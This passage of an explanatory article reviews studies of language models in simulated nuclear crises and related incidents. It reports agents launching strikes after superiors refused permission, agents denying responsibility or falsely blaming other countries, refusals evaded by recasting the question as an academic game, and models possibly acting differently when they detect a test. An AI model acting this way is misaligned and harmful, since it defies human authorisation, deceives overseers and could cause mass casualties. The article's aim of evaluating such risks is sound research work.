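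OpenAI had reduced its safeguards and set the agents to work on hacking, so break-ins were more likely than in normal use. Break-ins are also easier to document in a test, because a company testing its own model can keep detailed transcripts and call in outside researchers. An agent that misbehaved in a customer's office might leave a much poorer record, and the customer might not want to publish it.

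Secrecy is a larger problem with the military cases. The public learned of Petrov's alarm only in the 1990s, after the Soviet Union collapsed. The story of the Chinese ship came out months after the event because people spoke anonymously to reporters. Other nuclear-armed countries have published far less about their false alarms than the United States has, but they haven't necessarily had fewer.

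METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants independent investigators to examine serious incidents routinely. According to The Decoder, the investigators would ask which safeguards were active, whether an agent tried to deceive people and whether its training had caused the behaviour. METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months. OpenAI invited METR's investigators in voluntarily. No public account exists of the other AI errors that CNN's source said had occurred inside the intelligence agencies.

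## What language models do in simulated command

No public record describes an AI agent that disobeyed its owners while it controlled a weapon, so researchers have had to invent the situation. They describe a crisis to a language model, give it a role and a list of actions, and record which action it picks. This lets them repeat a crisis thousands of times and change one detail at a time. But the crisis is fictional, and the results depend heavily on how it is written and which actions are listed.

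### Escalating and disobeying

If a model plays a president in a war game and orders a nuclear strike, it escalates the war without exceeding its authority. The order may be terrible, but the researchers gave the model the role of president, and a president is entitled to order a strike. If the model instead plays an officer who needs a commander's approval for any nuclear strike, and it fires after the commander refuses, it has acted without authorisation, however small the strike.

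A model can escalate without disobeying, and the reverse is also possible. One that never disobeys might still recommend a nuclear attack whenever a president asks for options, while one that strongly favours peace might disable missiles against orders. Tests of escalation help a government decide whether to take a model's advice or delegate authority to it, but only tests of disobedience show whether the model would stop when a human refused permission.

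The best-known early studies measured escalation, and *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two from 2024. Rivera and colleagues had models run invented nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when the scenario changed. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both studies.

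### An agent with a superior

*Nuclear Deployed!* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment closest to the fear that AI will use weapons without human authorisation. It tested 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese company Alibaba in three stages.

1. **Setting the scene.** The model becomes an AI agent working for an invented country, Solaris. In two scenarios it runs military operations, either to make Solaris dominant or to defend it against invasion. In the other two it runs a genetics laboratory, either to win prizes or to stop a plague.
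2. **The crisis.** The agent chooses one action per round for up to 30 rounds. In the war scenarios it can send a drone, use one of four weapons, analyse the situation or send a message, including a request for permission to make a nuclear strike. A second language model describes what happens next. The run ends if the agent launches the strike or, in the laboratory, edits the genes of living people.
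3. **The questioning.** If the agent acted without asking anyone, its superior demands to know whether it was responsible.

The researchers made the second stage very hard. On average, three-quarters of the agent's actions turned out badly. The researchers told the second model that the agent could never win the war without the nuclear strike, but instructed it not to reveal this and to reject every request for permission. They also told the agent that the situation was real.

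Across models and scenarios, the agents generally took the catastrophic action in 13% to 99% of runs. The exception was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which refused to take part in the war scenarios more than 95% of the time but took part in the laboratory ones.

An agent could have launched a nuclear strike in only about 2,200 of the study's 14,400 simulations, so there is less evidence about weapons than the total suggests. The third stage accounts for 9,600 of the simulations. Half of the other 4,800 took place in the laboratory, and Claude's refusals removed nearly 200 more.

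#### Was it disobedience?

In these main runs, the agent's instructions gave it "full authority" over the use of weapons. It didn't have to ask permission, though it was supposed to consult its superiors when in doubt. An agent that launched without asking was using authority it already had, so the result is alarming for what it suggests about the agent's judgement, but it isn't evidence of disobedience.

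In 0% to 80% of the runs that ended in catastrophe, depending on the model and scenario, the agent had first requested permission. The answer was always no, so Xu and colleagues count these runs as deliberate disobedience. That is reasonable, because most people would expect a superior's refusal to override a general permission. But the instructions did not state this, and an agent with full authority could have treated the refusal as advice.

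A smaller experiment removes this doubt. The researchers changed the instructions to require the agent to get permission before the catastrophic action, and its superior either refused or did not answer. They tested only GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and ran each scenario 1,000 times. The table shows how many times the agent acted anyway.

| Scenario | No answer: acted without asking | No answer: asked, then acted | Refusal: acted without asking | Refusal: asked, then acted |
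|---|---|---|---|---|
| War, seeking dominance | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| War, resisting invasion | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Laboratory, seeking prizes | 0 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Laboratory, stopping a plague | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The agent launched 18 nuclear strikes in the invasion scenario, all unauthorised in the strict sense. Before three of them, it had asked for permission and received a clear refusal. Xu and colleagues conclude from the agent's written reasoning that it understood the rule and broke it deliberately.

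These numbers support two different conclusions. The first is that a plain instruction worked well. Every action in this test turned out badly, so the agent was under more pressure than in the main runs, but it broke the rule in at most about 1 run in 100. Most of the catastrophic behaviour in the headline figures seems to come from the authority the researchers had given the agent.

Launching without permission in 1 in 100 crises is far too often for nuclear weapons. At that rate, an agent would have a 63% chance of doing so at least once in a hundred crises. A few thousand tests could not show that an agent met Saltini and Pan's limit of 1 in 10 million a year, even if it obeyed in every one.

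The experiment has weaknesses as a forecast. It tested one old model, and the counts are so small that chance could explain much of the difference between scenarios. The agent also had no way to succeed within the rules, whereas a real commander could change the task, send help or accept defeat.

#### Why the agents launched

Xu and colleagues explain the agents' choices with a simple sum. For each action, the agent adds two scores:

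score = (effect on the task × importance of the task) + (effect on harmlessness × importance of harmlessness)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the task and harm each have an importance of 1. A conventional attack initially scores 0.6 for the task and −0.3 for harm, a total of 0.3. A nuclear strike scores 0.9 and −1, a total of −0.1, so the agent prefers the conventional attack. After several conventional attacks fail, the agent lowers its estimate of the task score for another one to −0.2, which brings the total to −0.5. The agent now prefers the nuclear strike, which still totals −0.1.

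The sum fits several results. GPT-4o launched more often when the researchers described the catastrophic action as more effective or made more of its other actions fail, and less often when they described worse consequences. The stated importance of the task had no clear effect, which does not fit the sum.

Letting the agent stop altogether for a score of 0 might make attacks less likely, because stopping would then score higher than either attack. When the researchers added an option to abandon the task, catastrophic actions fell sharply but remained frequent. An agent in a real command system should probably always have a way to report that it can't complete its task.

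Among ordinary models, those with higher scores on a reasoning test launched less often. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer, were an exception and launched unusually often. Only four of the 12 models were reasoning models, so their high rates are a warning sign but not an established trend.

#### What the agents told their superiors

In the third stage, the agent could admit the act, deny it, say it had no information, or blame someone else. Xu and colleagues count the last three as deception. In the war scenarios, the average rate of deception was 40% when the agent had sought dominance and 20% when it had resisted invasion. In a separate test of GPT-4o, the rate rose from 15% to 72% as the researchers made the consequences of admitting responsibility more severe.

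The set-up does not separate lying to the public from lying to a superior. The superior tells the agent that its answer will become public and that Solaris will face a military blockade if the agent admits the strike, and never asks for the truth in private. An agent that denies the strike may therefore be protecting its country, which is close to its original task. Even so, false accusation was the most common form of deception in most cases, and blaming another country for a nuclear strike could easily cause a second one.

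Like Narayanan and Kapoor, Xu and colleagues recommend keeping an agent disconnected from anything that could cause a catastrophe. They add that instructions in ordinary language can't guarantee safety, and their own experiment supports this. In 2025 they also thought that no AI system at the time could hack its way to more authority, but that looks much less certain since the break-in at Hugging Face.

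### Presidents with nobody above them

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested language models in a different role, as leaders of two invented nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

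Each turn, a model assesses the situation, predicts its opponent's next move, announces what it intends to do and then chooses an action, which need not match the announcement. Both sides choose at the same time. The 30 actions range from complete surrender through diplomacy and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital. Payne assigns each action a number for scoring, but the models see only the descriptions.

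The table gives the share of each model's games in which it reached each of four levels. A game between a model and its own copy counts twice, once for each side.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic strike | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

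Payne also reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, for example by announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration, in 95% of games. At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use, also in 95% of games. The second figure is higher than any single model's rate because only one of the two players has to reach that level.

The figures for tactical use may also be too high. Payne counts every action numbered 450 or above, but actions 850 and 950 are threats of a strategic strike, which a leader can make without having fired anything. He notes that this happened three times. The counts also include actions that happened by accident in the game rather than by a model's choice.

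#### The accident rule

Each time a model chooses a nuclear-level action, the game has a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three steps higher. Only the side whose action was replaced knows about the accident. Such accidents occurred in 86% of games.

The simulated games reached all-out nuclear war three times. Gemini chose it once, in a scenario where Payne had told it that the enemy was about to attack and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In the other two games, GPT-5.2 chose a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, and the accident rule turned each choice into all-out war.

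Payne uses the rule to represent miscommunication, technical failure and unauthorised action. The rule applied at random and was the only source of disobedience in the tournament. In those two games, it put GPT-5.2 in the position of a president whose forces went further than he had ordered.

#### Why no one backed down

Eight of the 30 actions are concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest action any model took was to return its forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of choices. Payne suggests that training may have left the models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treated any concession as fatal to their reputation.

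The rules may be a simpler explanation. After each turn, territory shifts towards the side that took the more escalatory action, and a large enough lead wins the game. The scenarios also discourage concessions. In one, the leader learns that backing down will make allies defect, and in another that defeat means prison or execution. Conceding would usually have brought a model closer to losing. All the players were models, so the tournament can't show whether people would have conceded more often under these rules.

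The effect of deadlines is the most useful finding for anyone who tests models. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost all four games against other models. With deadlines, it reached that level in every game and won six out of eight. Payne suspects that training had made it restrained and that the prospect of certain defeat overcame the restraint. He acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios, which were more frightening in the games with deadlines. Whichever caused the change, a tester who had seen only the games without deadlines would have thought GPT-5.2 much safer than it was.

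The models also deceived each other. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but from the middle of the escalation ladder upwards it went further than it had announced in 60% to 70% of cases. Misleading an enemy is part of the leader's job in this game, so this is not evidence that Claude would mislead the people it works for. *Nuclear Deployed!* tried to measure that in its third stage.

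### The same question five times

Jensen and colleagues, who work at CSIS and at Scale AI, a company that tests AI models, gave language models short scenarios instead of a game. Experts wrote 151 of them about nuclear policy, including 76 about escalation. In those 76, the model advises a nuclear-armed country and picks one of five answers: do not escalate, threaten conventional force, use conventional force, threaten nuclear force, or use nuclear force.

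The researchers created 9,514 prompts by putting different real countries in each scenario and sometimes adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each prompt five times to each of eight models, with the answer choices in random order, and collected about 380,000 responses.

Nuclear threats and nuclear use together made up from 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of escalation answers, and nearly all of these were threats. Both ERNIE and GLM are Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended using nuclear weapons more often than any other model did, but in only 1.9% of its answers. It also had the highest rate of recommending no escalation, at 58%.

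On average, a model gave the same answer all five times to only 43% of the escalation prompts. Some variation was inevitable because the researchers used a setting that allows some chance in the model's choice of words. If every prompt were equally uncertain, a model would have given its most likely answer about 84% of the time, and at least four of the five answers would have matched on about 83% of prompts. The actual figure was 67%, so the models must have been very consistent on some prompts and much less so on others.

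A president's adviser who consulted such a model once would see a definite recommendation and a short reason for it, but no sign that a second run might produce a different one. Jensen and colleagues recommend that researchers who evaluate models run them repeatedly, and anyone who used a model in a crisis would have even more need to do so.

The models' answers also depended on which country they were advising. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often for North Korea. This could be prejudice or a sensible response to North Korea's position, and the experiment can't show which because it has no correct answers. Three models chose nuclear options more often after the researchers added that the country's survival was at stake and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response.

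### Why the results are so far apart

The findings look contradictory, since one study found tactical nuclear use in most games and the other found nuclear use in under 2% of answers. Differences between models can't be the main reason for the gap, because both studies tested GPT-5.2, but the tests differ a great deal.

| | Xu and colleagues | Payne | Jensen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Military or laboratory agent | Head of state | Adviser to a country |
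| Decisions in one run | Up to 30 | Up to 40 | One |
| Opponent | None, but a second model reports setbacks | Another model trying to win | None |
| Actions to choose from | 12 | 30 | 5 in escalation scenarios |
| Effect of restraint | The task fails | The model usually loses ground | Nothing happens |
| Could the model disobey? | Yes, most clearly when it needed permission | No | No |

Part of the gap arises because Payne counts games, which lasted about 16 turns on average, and a single use of a nuclear weapon is enough for a game to count. If a model had a 1.9% chance of using one each turn, and the turns were independent, it would do so in about 26% of games. By the same calculation, the lowest and highest rates for nuclear threats and use combined, 8% and 23%, become 73% and 98% of games.

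Repetition could therefore explain much of the nuclear signalling in the tournament, since signalling requires even less of a leader than a threat does. It can't explain why models reached the level of tactical use in 64% to 86% of games. The tactical use probably comes from deadlines, a scoring rule that penalises restraint, and opponents who answer every move. Jensen and colleagues ask single questions, which have none of these features, so they can measure a model's first reaction but not what it would recommend after its earlier advice had failed.

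How often models use nuclear weapons depends on the situation, so neither result is the "true" rate. The game is closer to a long crisis in which one system advises a leader day after day, while the single question is closer to an official consulting a chatbot. The single question also makes models much easier to compare fairly.

Both studies mainly concern bad advice and authority that people might delegate to a model. The models had full authority in Payne's tournament but only made recommendations in the benchmark. A government could take both studies as good reasons to keep a model away from decisions about nuclear war, but neither shows whether the model would obey an order to stop.

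### Japanese, academic games and newer models

The language of the question can also affect what a model recommends. Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same history of nine rounds of rising tension between two invented countries and asks each model for the final move. Only the model's side has nuclear weapons, so a launch wins the game with no risk of retaliation. According to Jensen and colleagues, some of the models recommended a strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. The facts of the crisis were the same in both languages, so a government that tested a model in one language could be misled about what the model would do in another.

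Touchent also found that several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer a direct question about whether to launch, but all nine models took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. Refusals that depend on how the task is described are a weak safeguard for a weapon. There is a similar contrast between *Nuclear Deployed!*, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet almost always refused to fight a war it had been told was real, and the tournament, where the later Claude Sonnet 4 played a leader in a simulated war and reached the level of tactical use in most of its games. These were different models, so the way the war was described may not fully explain the difference.

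Models may behave differently when they can tell that a crisis is invented. *Nuclear Deployed!* told its agents that their war was real, but the scenario was not very convincing, because it was set in a country called Solaris and offered a nuclear strike as a menu option. A model that recognises a test might launch because nobody can get hurt, or hold back because someone is watching, so none of these percentages can be applied to a real command post.

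These results may not carry over to current models either. Developers have since released more capable systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, which is newer than any OpenAI model in the three larger studies. Newer models may follow instructions more reliably, or they may be more persistent when an instruction prevents them from completing their task. The benchmark's scenarios and the tournament's code are public, so other researchers can repeat both with newer models. The test by Xu and colleagues most needs repeating, but they promised their code only on request.

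None of these experiments tests whether an agent would take over a weapons system it had no access to, either. The researchers included a nuclear strike among the available actions, so even an agent that disobeyed its superior already had the means to launch. A test of takeover would have to omit that action, put a mock launch system behind real security controls on an isolated network, and give the agent an ordinary task that it could finish faster by breaking in.
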